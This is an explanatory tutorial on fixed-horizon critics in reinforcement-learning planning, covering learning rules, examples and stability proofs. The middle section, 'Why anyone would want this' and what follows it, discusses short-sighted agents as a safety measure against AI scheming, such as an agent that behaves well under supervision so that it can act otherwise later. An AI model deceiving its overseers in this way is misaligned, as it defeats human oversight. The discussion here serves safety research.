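# Fixed-horizon value functions as short-range critics in planning

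## What does a critic do at the edge of a search, and why make it short-sighted?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Many agents also plan by simulating the next few steps with a model of their surroundings and comparing how different courses of action turn out. Long simulations take time and accumulate errors, so the planner stops after a few steps and uses a learned function, the critic, to estimate what the rest of the future is worth. An ordinary critic's estimate covers all of that future, while a fixed-horizon critic estimates only the reward over the next h steps, for some chosen number h.

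### Rewards, returns and values

A delivery robot in a warehouse stands at a fork between two one-way corridors. The left corridor has a parcel two steps in, worth 1 point, and nothing beyond it. The right corridor is empty for 199 steps, and on the 200th the robot completes a delivery worth 100 points. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the robot's position. At each time step the robot takes an action, receives a reward (usually 0) and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state.

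The robot's task is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards. In the notation of De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, the return from time t is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each R is a reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99 the parcel contributes 0.99 points. The delivery contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 13.5, so the long corridor is much the better choice.

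A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and a first action, for an agent that follows a particular policy from there on. At the fork, the value of going right and continuing is 13.5 and the value of going left is 0.99. An agent that already knew both values could choose the better action without planning. A critic is a learned approximation to a value function, usually trained by temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. Updating one prediction towards another is called bootstrapping.

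The warehouse robot could keep its values in a table with a couple of hundred entries. A robot with a camera needs function approximation, because it will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. A function approximator, such as a neural network, computes a value from a description of the state, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar ones. De Asis and colleagues note that temporal-difference methods converge under mild conditions when the values are stored in a table, but lose that guarantee with function approximation.

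### Three steps of search, hundreds of steps of foresight

Suppose now that the agent has a model that predicts the next state and reward, along with a critic V that is decent but imperfect. In a depth-limited search the planner proposes sequences of d actions and runs each one through the model. The state where a simulated sequence stops is a leaf, and the planner scores the whole sequence as

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^d V(s_d).$$

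The planner then executes the first action of the best sequence and searches again from the resulting state. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control.

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained one algorithm on 104 simulated control tasks, from turning a tap to making a four-legged body run. The planner searches only 3 decisions ahead, although episodes last between 100 and 500 decisions. At every decision it samples 512 action sequences, 24 of them from a learned policy, scores them by the formula above, and re-centres its sampling on the 64 best. It repeats this six times or a little more, then executes one action.

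Such a shallow search can work because the critic estimates the rewards that come after the search stops. At the fork, a 3-step search without a critic scores the left corridor at 0.99 and the right at 0, so the robot goes left for the parcel. With an accurate ordinary critic, the leaf three steps down the right corridor has a value of about 13.9, which is again 13.5 when discounted back to the fork, so the robot goes right. If the delivery were worth 5 points instead of 100, the right corridor would score only 0.68 and the robot would turn left. The three simulated steps would be the same, but the choice would change because of a reward 197 steps past the end of the search.

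If every step gave the same reward forever, the share of the return beyond step n, which the critic estimates, would be γⁿ. Hansen and colleagues simulate three steps and use a discount of 0.99 for most of their longer tasks, so the critic would account for about 97% of the return.

Hansen and colleagues point out that a planner maximising reward over a short window alone finds only locally optimal behaviour, and that adding a value at the leaf restores an estimate of the full long-run objective. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) similarly argues that in robotics too short a prediction horizon produces myopic decisions, and that a value function at the end lets the controller in effect reason over an infinite one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts TD-MPC2 with PETS, which has no value at the leaf and so must run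 longer simulations to capture distant reward, causing model errors to compound.

Recent planners still use this design. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, also search three steps by default before applying an ordinary critic. A wrong leaf value can change which plan is chosen, and therefore which data the agent collects next, so they train several critics and subtract a penalty from the leaf value where the critics disagree. Together with two other changes, this raised the average return on a hard balancing task from 98 to 387, though with a standard deviation of 255 across runs. That comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the leaf values. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies the value function at every waypoint of the simulated path, not only the last.

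An agent can even act without searching. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe DreamerV3, which simulates 16 steps at a time during training and then picks actions directly from a policy network. Its discount of 0.997 puts 95% of the weight on rewards beyond those 16 steps, and they include the critic to account for those rewards. DreamerV3 learned from scratch to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task with sparse rewards and a long chain of prerequisites.

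So search depth and foresight are separate settings. With a perfect critic, one step of lookahead would be enough to act optimally over any horizon. Limiting how far ahead such an agent considers consequences therefore requires restricting the critic as well as the search depth.

### A discount fades, a cut-off ends

The obvious objection is that a discount factor already restricts the critic. It does so only gradually. De Asis and colleagues define the fixed-horizon return as the same sum stopped after h rewards:

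$$G_t^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} R_{t+h}$$

The sum has fewer terms if the episode ends sooner. Because the sum is finite, γ can be 1 even in a task that never ends, so every reward inside the horizon counts in full. The table compares this with ordinary discounting, again for a steady reward at every step.

| How future reward counts | Weight beyond step 3 | Weight beyond step 100 | Weight beyond step 500 |
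|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.95 (TD-MPC2, 100-decision tasks) | 86% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| Discount 0.99 (TD-MPC2, 500-decision tasks) | 97% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Discount 0.997 (DreamerV3) | 99% | 74% | 22% |
| Cut-off at 100 steps, no discount | 97% | 0 | 0 |

People often describe a discount of 0.99 as a horizon of about 100 steps, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Over the first few steps, it resembles a fixed cut-off at step 100, and both put 97% of their weight after step 3. But the discount also puts 37% of its weight after step 100, while the cut-off puts none.

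The percentages also understate the difference, because they assume that rewards stay the same size. Under a discount, a large enough later reward can always outweigh an earlier one. At 0.99, a reward on the 500th step has to be roughly 150 times as large as one on the next step to count equally, and a reward on the 1,000th step roughly 23,000 times as large, though in practice a neural network may be too inaccurate to register rewards discounted that heavily. By contrast, if the warehouse robot has a 3-step search and an exact critic that counts 10 further steps, the delivery at step 200 has no effect on its choice at the fork, whether it is worth 100 points or a billion.

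### Why anyone would want this

The warehouse robot with the short critic takes the parcel and misses the delivery, which counts against using a short critic. Two different communities each offer a reason to consider one anyway.

De Asis and colleagues wanted to make learning stable. An ordinary critic learns partly from its own predictions. When this is combined with function approximation and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated, the estimates can diverge. This combination is known as the deadly triad. De Asis and colleagues instead train the prediction for h steps on the prediction for h − 1 steps, so no value function learns from itself. Their argument does not concern safety, and in their experiments the agents act directly on the learned values, without lookahead search. They mention fixed-horizon critics for agents with a separate policy network only as possible future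 work.

The other motive is a hope about safety. Some of the most worrying behaviour that researchers imagine in advanced AI consists of long schemes, in which an agent gives up reward now to get more later, for example by behaving well under supervision so that it can do something else afterwards. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post from March 2021, describes deception in these terms and reduces it to a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode presses the button. Refraining is the analogue of scheming, because the agent gives up reward now to avoid a larger loss later. With a discount factor γ between episodes, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so unlike an agent with a cut-off, even one that discounts the future steeply refrains if γ is above 0.1.

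One hope for preventing long-term deception by planning agents is to have them do as much of their planning as possible by explicit search, where people can inspect the simulated states, and as little as possible inside an opaque value estimate. Designers would then reduce the search depth. An agent that can't plan more than a dozen steps ahead would be unable to carry out a deception that takes thousands of steps to succeed.

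That last step fails with an ordinary critic at the leaves. A 12-step search at a discount of 0.99 leaves 89% of the weight with the critic. Making the search shallower shifts even more of the decision onto the critic, which is the hardest part to inspect. The argument works only if the critic is short-sighted too, which is why fixed-horizon value functions, a tool built for stable learning, are interesting for safety.

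What counts as a step also matters. For a robot, a step may last a fraction of a second. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training as a safety measure, treats a step as whatever the agent does between one response from its environment and the next. For a language model, that can mean writing a whole set of software tests. The paper warns that very long or consequential single steps are hard to evaluate. A limit of twelve steps therefore doesn't guarantee modest plans.

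### Three meanings of "myopic"

People call all of this myopia, and the word covers at least three different properties.

"Myopic" can describe an agent's objective. *Planning Horizon*, a section of a standard AI textbook, calls an agent "greedy or myopic" when it looks only one time step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues use the word similarly. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the present reward plus the value of the next state, while myopic optimisation ignores the next state's value, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. A fixed-horizon critic extends the horizon from one step to a chosen number of steps.

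Roboticists more often use "myopic" to describe behaviour. A controller that drives into a dead end because its simulation stopped short of the wall is myopic in this sense, whatever its designers wanted it to maximise. A system's behaviour can be more or less far-sighted than its objective. If the warehouse robot had an ordinary critic that had learned badly and valued the right-hand leaf at 0.5, it would take the parcel despite a long-range objective. With a small reward for each step down the right corridor, it would go all the way to the delivery even if its objective covered only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. They also create far-sighted behaviour deliberately, by having an overseer reward actions that look useful for the future.

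The safety hope is that a short-sighted system will have no incentive to influence the far future. Farquhar and colleagues formalise this using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. They prove that an agent trained by their method has control incentives over the current state, the current reward and the overseer's current approval, but none over later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner also has them over every later step. *Myopia*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, combines objective and incentive in describing a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current task and does not try to influence future outcomes.

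The theorem describes the training objective, and a trained network doesn't necessarily optimize for exactly what its training rewarded. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the training alone doesn't ensure the cognition. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes the incentive reinforcement learning would otherwise create for a multi-step scheme, so a model that has acquired such an aim from another source may still act on it.

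## How is a critic trained to predict exactly h steps of reward?

An agent can train a fixed-horizon critic on the same experience as an ordinary critic, with nearly the same update. The main change is that the agent keeps a separate prediction for every horizon from 1 to h, and trains each on the prediction for the horizon one step shorter.

### The recursion

The first term of the fixed-horizon return is the next reward, and the rest is a sum of h − 1 rewards that starts one step later:

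$$G_t^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1}^{h-1}$$

The fixed-horizon value of a state s under a policy π is the average of this return when the agent starts in s and follows π:

$$v_\pi^h(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t^h \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Averaging both sides of the first equation gives the recursion that De Asis and colleagues build on:

$$v_\pi^h(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi^{h-1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,], \qquad v_\pi^0(s) = 0$$

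An ordinary value function satisfies the same equation without the superscripts, so it depends on itself. Each fixed-horizon value function depends instead on the one for the next shorter horizon, down to horizon 0. With no steps left, there is no reward to count, so the value at horizon 0 is exactly zero in every state and the agent doesn't have to learn it.

An agent without a model of its surroundings can't compute these averages, but it can sample them. After each step from one state to the next, it makes this update for every h from 1 to H, the longest horizon it wants to learn:

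$$V^h(S_t) \leftarrow V^h(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{h-1}(S_{t+1}) - V^h(S_t)\,]$$

V is the agent's estimate of v, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves V. A single transition updates all H predictions for the state the agent has just left. If the agent acts on the critic alone, without search, H is also the number of steps of reward it considers in each decision.

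De Asis and colleagues call this one-step fixed-horizon temporal-difference (FHTD) learning. The horizon-1 prediction is trained only on observed rewards. Once it is accurate, the horizon-2 prediction has an accurate target, and so on for each longer horizon. This is also the intuition behind their convergence proofs.

### A loop with a reward in it

For example, suppose an agent moves through three states in a cycle, A → B → C → A, and earns a reward of 6 for leaving C and nothing for the other two moves. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The agent has no choices to make, and the recursion gives the values directly. At horizon 1, only C has a nonzero value, which is 6. At horizon 2, leaving B earns nothing but leads to C with one step left, so B is worth 0 + 6 = 6. At horizon 4, leaving C earns 6 and leads to A with three steps left, just enough to reach C and leave it again, so C is worth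 6 + 6 = 12.

| Horizon h | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Gain over h − 1 from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The right-hand half of the table shows each value minus the one above it. Neighbouring horizons differ by one step, so this difference is the reward the agent should expect on step h. From A the reward arrives on step 3, from B on step 2, and from C on steps 1 and 4.

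An ordinary critic can't predict exactly h steps of reward. Without a discount, its value is infinite in all three states. A discount of 0.99 makes the value finite, at about 198 for A, 200 for B and 202 for C, but a state that gave a reward of 1.98 on every step forever would also have a value of 198.

Suppose that the agent in this example starts in A with every prediction at zero and uses a step size of 1. After nine steps, or three laps, all twelve values in the table are correct. By then, an ordinary critic trained without a discount has reached 6, 6 and 12 for A, B and C, the same values as horizon 4. From then on, the fixed-horizon predictions no longer change, but the ordinary critic keeps adding 6 to its estimate for C every second lap.

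De Asis and colleagues conjecture that long horizons need no more data than an ordinary critic, even though each has to wait for the shorter ones to be learned. If all predictions start from the same initial values, the longest horizon receives the same updates as an ordinary critic for the first H − 1 steps. They tested the conjecture on a random walk over 19 states with a reward of 1 at one end and −1 at the other. Over 10,000 runs, the error at longer horizons approached the ordinary critic's error without exceeding it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small task with the values stored in a table.

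*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed-horizon learning to explain an agent's decisions. It replaces the single value of an action with a list of the expected reward on each future step. For the warehouse robot at its fork, the list for the right corridor would be 199 zeros followed by 100, and the list for the left would have a 1 on the second step and zeros after it. A person can compare the two and see why the robot turned right. The list can also give the probability of an event on each step. It ends after H steps, and for rewards between −1 and 1, Ruggeri and colleagues bound the discounted reward it omits by γᴴ/(1 − γ).

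### When the agent also chooses

So far the policy has been given. An agent that wants to improve its policy needs values for actions as well as states. The most it can earn in h steps after taking a particular action is the immediate reward plus the most it can earn in h − 1 steps from wherever it lands. De Asis and colleagues turn this into fixed-horizon Q-learning:

$$Q^h(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q^h(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{h-1}(S_{t+1}, a') - Q^h(S_t, A_t)\,]$$

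Again, Q⁰ is zero everywhere. The only new element is the maximum, which picks the action with the highest shorter-horizon value in the next state.

Each horizon now has its own greedy action, meaning the action with the highest predicted value, and these can differ. At the warehouse fork with no discount, the left corridor is better for every horizon from 2 to 199, because the parcel is in range and the delivery isn't. From horizon 200 on, the right corridor is better. If the robot follows its 200-step prediction and turns right, the predictions for 2 to 199 steps have to be trained for a policy that turns left, using data from one that turns right. Learning about one policy from another policy's data is called off-policy learning, and fixed-horizon control can't avoid it, even if the agent never explores. Q-learning still works because its target uses the best next action, whatever the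 agent actually does next.

One step before the fork, the robot is 201 steps from the delivery. Its 200-step prediction there is 1 point, because with 199 steps left at the fork, the best it can do is fetch the parcel. But when it reaches the fork and uses the 200-step prediction again, it turns right. The prediction is calculated with a shrinking window, which has one fewer step left after each move, but the robot uses a sliding window that always looks 200 steps ahead. The 1-point value is therefore correct under the recursion, but it describes a plan the robot doesn't follow.

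How often the best action changes with the horizon depends on the task. De Asis and colleagues generated 1,000 random 8 × 8 grids, gave each square a whole-number reward from −3 to 3, and computed the best action for every horizon up to 64. The best action differed from the 64-step choice mostly at the shortest horizons. But these grids have rewards everywhere, and 64 steps were enough to find the optimal policy. The warehouse has a single distant reward, and every horizon from 2 to 199 leads to the left corridor, which is the wrong choice in the long run.

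Each horizon depends only on shorter ones, so an agent with ten horizons can add an eleventh later without affecting the first ten. De Asis (2024), in *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier paper, also tries using all the horizons to choose each action. The agent finds the greedy action for each horizon and usually executes the most common one. Short horizons become accurate first, so they should have the most influence early in training, and longer ones should gain influence as their greedy actions come to agree. On a five-state chain, where each step forward loses a point and stopping gives a larger reward the further the agent has gone, this vote collected substantially more reward than following the longest horizon alone. The vote includes no horizon longer than H, so the cut-off remains at H steps.

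### Cutting the number of updates

The one-step method makes H updates after every step of experience. If only the H-step prediction is needed, the agent can use a Monte Carlo method instead. It waits H steps, adds up the rewards, and moves the prediction for the starting state towards the sum. This needs only one value function and no bootstrapping, but the agent can't update its prediction for a state until H steps after visiting it, and a sum of many random rewards is a noisy target.

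In between, the agent can add up n observed rewards and then bootstrap from a prediction n steps shorter:

$$\hat{G}_{t:t+n}^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V^{h-n}(S_{t+n})$$

If H is a multiple of n, the agent only has to learn horizons n, 2n, 3n and so on up to H. De Asis and colleagues count n − 1 additions and H/n updates per step, for a total of n − 1 + H/n operations. This total is smallest when n is the square root of H, so for H = 64 the best choice is n = 8, which takes 7 + 8 = 15 operations per step.

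| Method, for H = 64 | Value functions to learn | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 64 | 64 |
| 8-step | 8 | 15 |
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 64 |
| FHTD(λ) | 64 | about 2,000 |

This count weights adding two numbers and updating a prediction equally. That is reasonable when the predictions are stored in a table, but with a separate neural network for each horizon, an update takes far more computation than an addition. The middle column then matters more, and Monte Carlo requires the least computation.

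De Asis and colleagues observe that agents that choose their own actions lose the saving from skipping horizons. Suppose an agent updates its 64-step prediction from eight observed rewards. Those rewards reflect the best 64-step behaviour only if the agent's second action was greedy for 63 steps, its third for 62, and so on down to 57. Checking this requires the predictions for horizons 57 to 63, which the agent skipped to save work. Based on the grid experiment, De Asis and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns each of the first few horizons, where most of the disagreement is, and skips only after that. This would be an approximation, and in a task like the warehouse the important disagreement comes much later.

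FHTD(λ), in the last row of the table, blends all these lengths. Its target is the next reward plus γ times a weighted average of two estimates of the h − 1 rewards after it. The current prediction for the next state has weight 1 − λ, and the blended target for that state, which the agent computes the same way one step later, has weight λ. With λ = 0 this is the one-step method, and with λ = 1 it is Monte Carlo. The agent can use any value in between and change λ as it learns. But it has to learn all H value functions and, for each, revisit up to H recent states, so the computation grows with the square of H.

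De Asis and colleagues compared these methods on a 5 × 5 chequered board, where a randomly moving agent gains a point on squares of one colour, loses a point on the other and receives 11 for reaching an exit. Each method had to predict the total reward over the next 32 steps. After 20 episodes, methods that used more observed rewards were more accurate. By 200 episodes, the one-step method was as accurate as the others. FHTD(λ) was less tolerant of large step sizes than the n-step methods.

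An older experiment favours bootstrapping more clearly. In *TD Networks* (2004), Sutton and Tanner trained a chain of 25 predictions on a seven-state random walk, each predicting a signal one step further ahead than the last. They trained on the same recorded sequence until the predictions stopped changing. With only 50 steps of data, the error of the 25-step prediction was 0.129 with bootstrapping and 0.297 with Monte Carlo. When they instead updated once after each step, neither method was clearly better. The two experiments are compatible because bootstrapping makes better use of a small amount of data but needs many updates for information to pass from the shorter horizons to the longer ones. After 20 episodes on the chequered board, that information may not have travelled far.

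### One network for all horizons

De Asis and colleagues limit the computation in another way, which also works for control. They use a single neural network whose hidden layers feed a separate set of outputs for each horizon. Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over all H horizons. The target for horizon h is the reward plus the discounted highest prediction for horizon h − 1 at the next state. Training treats that prediction as a fixed number, even though it comes from the same network. A longer horizon only adds outputs to the last layer, and a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. De Asis and colleagues trained such a network with 64 horizons to land a simulated spacecraft. They suggest that predicting so many related quantities may also help the hidden layers learn useful features.

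When the horizons share hidden layers, an update for horizon 10 also changes the horizon 9 prediction that serves as its target. The simple stability argument relies on the horizons being separate, so it no longer strictly applies. De Asis argues in the thesis that it still holds if the hidden layers converge or change slowly.

### Other ways to weight the rewards

Because each prediction belongs to a known horizon, the agent can give each step a weight of its own. To learn the average reward over h steps instead of the sum, it uses the target

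$$\tfrac{1}{h}R_{t+1} + \tfrac{h-1}{h}V^{h-1}(S_{t+1})$$

In the loop, the three-step average from A is 6 / 3 = 2. Averages keep the predictions for short and long horizons at a similar size, which De Asis suggests may be easier for a neural network to represent.

Hyperbolic discounting is a more interesting case. Psychologists and economists use it to describe people who prefer a small reward today to a larger one tomorrow, but who would wait the extra day if both were a year away. The weight falls as 1/(1 + k × delay), where k sets how impatient the agent is. An ordinary critic can't learn this by bootstrapping from itself, because it needs the weight to shrink by the same factor at every step. A fixed-horizon critic can use

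$$\frac{1}{1 + k(H - h)}R_{t+1} + V^{h-1}(S_{t+1})$$

With k = 1 and H = 4, the successive weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the value of C in the loop is 6 + 6/4 = 7.5. The cut-off is necessary because the hyperbolic sum would otherwise grow without limit with a steady reward at every step.

The drawback of this flexibility, compared with the plain recursion, is that the weights depend on H, so the shorter predictions are only parts of the longest one. In the example, the one-step value of C is 1.5 instead of 6. Adding a fifth step later would change all the weights, and the agent would have to relearn every prediction.

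### From rain forecasts to a general method

The idea dates from the beginnings of temporal-difference learning. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton considered predicting each day whether it will rain a week later. Monday's forecast is for the following Monday and Tuesday's is for the following Tuesday, so Tuesday's forecast can't serve as a training target for Monday's. Sutton's solution was to forecast rain at every interval from one to seven days ahead. Tuesday's six-day forecast is for the same day as Monday's seven-day forecast, so it can serve as the target.

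Each of these forecasts is of a single event. The same paper also shows how to predict quantities that add up over time, and combining the two ideas gives the fixed-horizon recursion. Sutton reported no experiment with the fixed-interval method. De Asis and colleagues attribute this to the computation it needs, which grows in proportion to the horizon. In an early test, Sutton and Tanner used a chain of 25 predictions, but again they predicted a single signal and did not try to choose good actions.

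The equations have a separate history in dynamic programming, where they are used to solve tasks with a real deadline. De Asis gives the example of an agent that must gather as many resources as possible and be home within an hour. It should use the ten-minute values when ten minutes are left and the five-minute values when five are left, because the time in which it can collect reward really is shrinking. If the agent has a model, it can compute the values exactly by starting at the deadline and working backwards.

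VP and Bhatnagar (2021), in *Finite Horizon Q-learning*, learn these values from samples instead. They cite a 1998 algorithm by Garcia and Ndiaye that lacked a rigorous convergence proof, and they supply a proof for values stored in a table. Their version is more general than De Asis and colleagues' because the last stage can have a nonzero value, and the rewards and the behaviour of the environment can change from stage to stage. That generality requires more data, since a transition observed at stage 3 may not apply at stage 7, whereas De Asis and colleagues use every transition to update every horizon.

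VP and Bhatnagar tested their method on a simulated local electricity grid, where the decisions are how much power to buy and how much to draw from a battery. Over ten stages, the method's average cost was 2.36, against 3.99 for buying only what the battery can't cover and 5.66 for keeping the battery full. These simple rules are easy to beat, so the result mainly shows that the algorithm works.

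De Asis and colleagues' contribution was to use these values in tasks with no deadline. Their agent learns predictions up to H steps and always acts on the H-step prediction, however long the task lasts. They present the H-step prediction as an approximation to the ordinary value. If no reward is larger than R_max and γ is below 1, the two differ by at most γᴴR_max/(1 − γ). For rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, an ordinary value can be as high as 100, and a 500-step prediction is within 0.66 of it. Someone who wants a short-sighted agent would use the same algorithm but deliberately choose an H small enough to make the approximation poor.

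### The same horizon under a different policy

The term "fixed-horizon" is also used for methods that fix the number of observed rewards in each update but still use an ordinary value estimate for the rewards after them. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) uses the term this way. It criticises such methods because an unsuitable horizon, three steps in its example, can keep an agent from finding the best behaviour. It proposes a return function that takes the number of steps as an input, so that learning can combine stretches of different lengths.

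A closer relative is the method in *Composite Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker, 2019), developed at about the same time as that of De Asis and colleagues. It splits the ordinary value into a truncated value for the first n steps and a shifted value for everything after that. The agent can learn the parts at different rates, and it acts on their sum. If all the rates are equal, the method is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning. As in fixed-horizon Q-learning, the target for the truncated value over i steps is the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for i − 1 steps from the next state. But fixed-horizon Q-learning takes the next action that is best for the remaining i − 1 steps, while Kalweit and colleagues take the one that is best for the full return Q. They point out that letting each horizon follow its own policy can lead to poor behaviour in the long run.

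Fixed-horizon Q-learning is the better choice, however, for someone who wants a short-sighted critic, because the truncated value can depend on rewards beyond the horizon. If the warehouse robot is again one step before the fork, and the critic predicts 10 steps of undiscounted reward, fixed-horizon Q-learning gives 1, because the robot can reach the parcel within 10 steps. The truncated value is 0, because a robot that maximises the full return will turn right into the empty corridor. If the delivery about 200 steps away were worth only half a point, that robot would turn left and the truncated value would rise to 1, even though the 10-step sum never includes that delivery.

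De Asis and colleagues' own prediction update behaves the same way if it evaluates a far-sighted policy. It sums exactly h rewards, but the policy may choose actions to earn rewards after those h steps. Fixed-horizon Q-learning avoids this when its values are exact, because it assumes that every action after the first is the best one for the steps left in the window.

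## Why is fixed-horizon learning stable where ordinary learning can diverge?

An ordinary critic can diverge because raising a prediction can also raise its target. A fixed-horizon critic with separate weights for each horizon avoids this feedback loop, so its predictions converge, though possibly to values that are badly wrong.

### Two states and one weight

The smallest example of the problem has two states and a single weight w. The critic uses linear function approximation, which means it predicts a state's value by multiplying the state's features by learned weights. The first state's only feature is 1 and the second's is 2, so the predicted values are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0.

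Suppose the agent trains only on the transition from the first state to the second. The target for the first state is 0 + γ · 2w, so the ordinary update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w$$

If γ is above 0.5, the bracket is greater than 1 for any positive step size, and w grows without limit unless it starts at zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so a weight of 10 reaches about 115,000 after 100 updates. A smaller step size only slows the growth. Each update moves the prediction towards its target, but raising w by 1 raises the target by 1.98, so the gap widens.

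This example contains all three parts of the deadly triad, and removing any one stops the growth. If the agent stored its values in a table, the first prediction could rise without raising the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return, which is zero. The data is also off-policy, because the agent keeps training only on the step into the second state. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second state leads back to itself forever, so an agent that followed this path would soon spend all its time there. Each update there moves a prediction of 2w towards 1.98w, which lowers w.

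A fixed-horizon critic has a separate weight for each horizon:

$$w_h \leftarrow w_h + \alpha\,(2\gamma\, w_{h-1} - w_h), \qquad w_0 = 0$$

The target for w₁ is zero, so w₁ shrinks by the same fraction at every update. Once w₁ is close to zero, the target for w₂ is too, and then w₂ also shrinks. The weights settle one after another because changing a weight never changes its own target.

The weights for longer horizons can still grow for a while. If every weight starts at 10, with the same α and γ as before, the 10-step weight climbs to about 1,250 by the 81st update because the weights for shorter horizons have not settled yet. The ordinary weight has passed 19,000 by then. The 10-step weight then falls to about 13 by the 200th update and 0.01 by the 300th, while the ordinary weight keeps growing.

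### The same argument with many weights

With more features, the weights form a vector **w**, and three matrices describe the problem. Φ has one row of features for each state. D is a diagonal matrix with each state's share of the training data. P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy that the agent is evaluating. Averaged over the data, both kinds of learning make updates of the form

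$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{b} - A\mathbf{w})$$

For a fixed **b** and a small enough step size, the weights settle if A is positive definite, meaning that **x**ᵀA**x** is positive for every nonzero vector **x**. De Asis and colleagues compare the two matrices:

$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = \Phi^{\top} D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi, \qquad A_{\text{fixed}} = \Phi^{\top} D\,\Phi$$

For the fixed-horizon matrix, **x**ᵀA**x** is the average squared prediction that the weights **x** would produce on the training data, so it can't be negative. P does not appear in this matrix, so a mismatch between the data and the policy can't make the update unstable. The shorter horizon's predictions enter only through **b**, which eventually stops changing, so each horizon is in effect a separate regression problem.

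An ordinary critic's target contains the same weights that the agent is updating, which puts −γP into the matrix A. A is still positive definite when the agent trains on data from the policy it is evaluating, but it may not be with other data. In the two-state example, A is a single number. If the agent trains only on the first transition, A is 1 for the fixed-horizon critic and 1 − 2γ = −0.98 for the ordinary one.

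More balanced data may not stabilize the ordinary critic. In *Chaining Value Functions for Off-Policy Learning*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2022) consider the version where the second state leads back to itself, with half the data from each state. The fixed-horizon number is then 2.5, and the ordinary one is 2.5 − 3γ. At γ = 0.99 the ordinary number is −0.47, which is negative, so ordinary learning still diverges.

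De Asis and colleagues describe ΦᵀDΦ as always positive definite, but this holds only if the data cover enough states and no feature is redundant. If a feature is redundant, the weights can change in some directions without changing any prediction. The update never moves the weights in those directions, so the predictions still settle.

### Baird's counterexample

In 1995, Leemon Baird published the best-known test problem for this kind of divergence. It has seven states and two actions. One action leads to a random state among the first six, and the other always leads to the seventh. The agent usually takes the first action but has to evaluate a policy that always takes the second. Ordinary temporal-difference learning diverges on this problem, even though all rewards are zero and the critic's eight weights can represent the correct values exactly.

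De Asis and colleagues trained a fixed-horizon critic on this problem with horizons up to H = 100. They used importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the evaluated policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, the weights of the 100-step prediction oscillated widely at first, then converged to give the correct value of zero in every state. The paper lists the seventh initial weight as 0, which is probably a misprint, because De Asis's later thesis and the standard version of the example both use 10.

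The early oscillation has the same cause as the temporary growth in the two-state example. All horizons started with the same weights, so the 100-step prediction at first behaved like an ordinary critic.

De Asis tested this explanation in the thesis by changing the order of the updates. The test used averaged updates over all the states at once to remove the effects of random sampling. The oscillation appeared again when all 100 horizons learned together for 400 rounds, but disappeared when each horizon finished its 400 rounds before the next one started. An agent that learns as it acts can't always wait for one horizon to finish before starting the next, but it can update the horizons from shortest to longest on each new transition, so that each target is as recent as possible. Over 30 runs, this order greatly reduced the early error.

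### What the two theorems require

Baird's problem tests prediction for a fixed policy. De Asis and colleagues also prove two theorems about fixed-horizon Q-learning, in which every horizon has its own best action.

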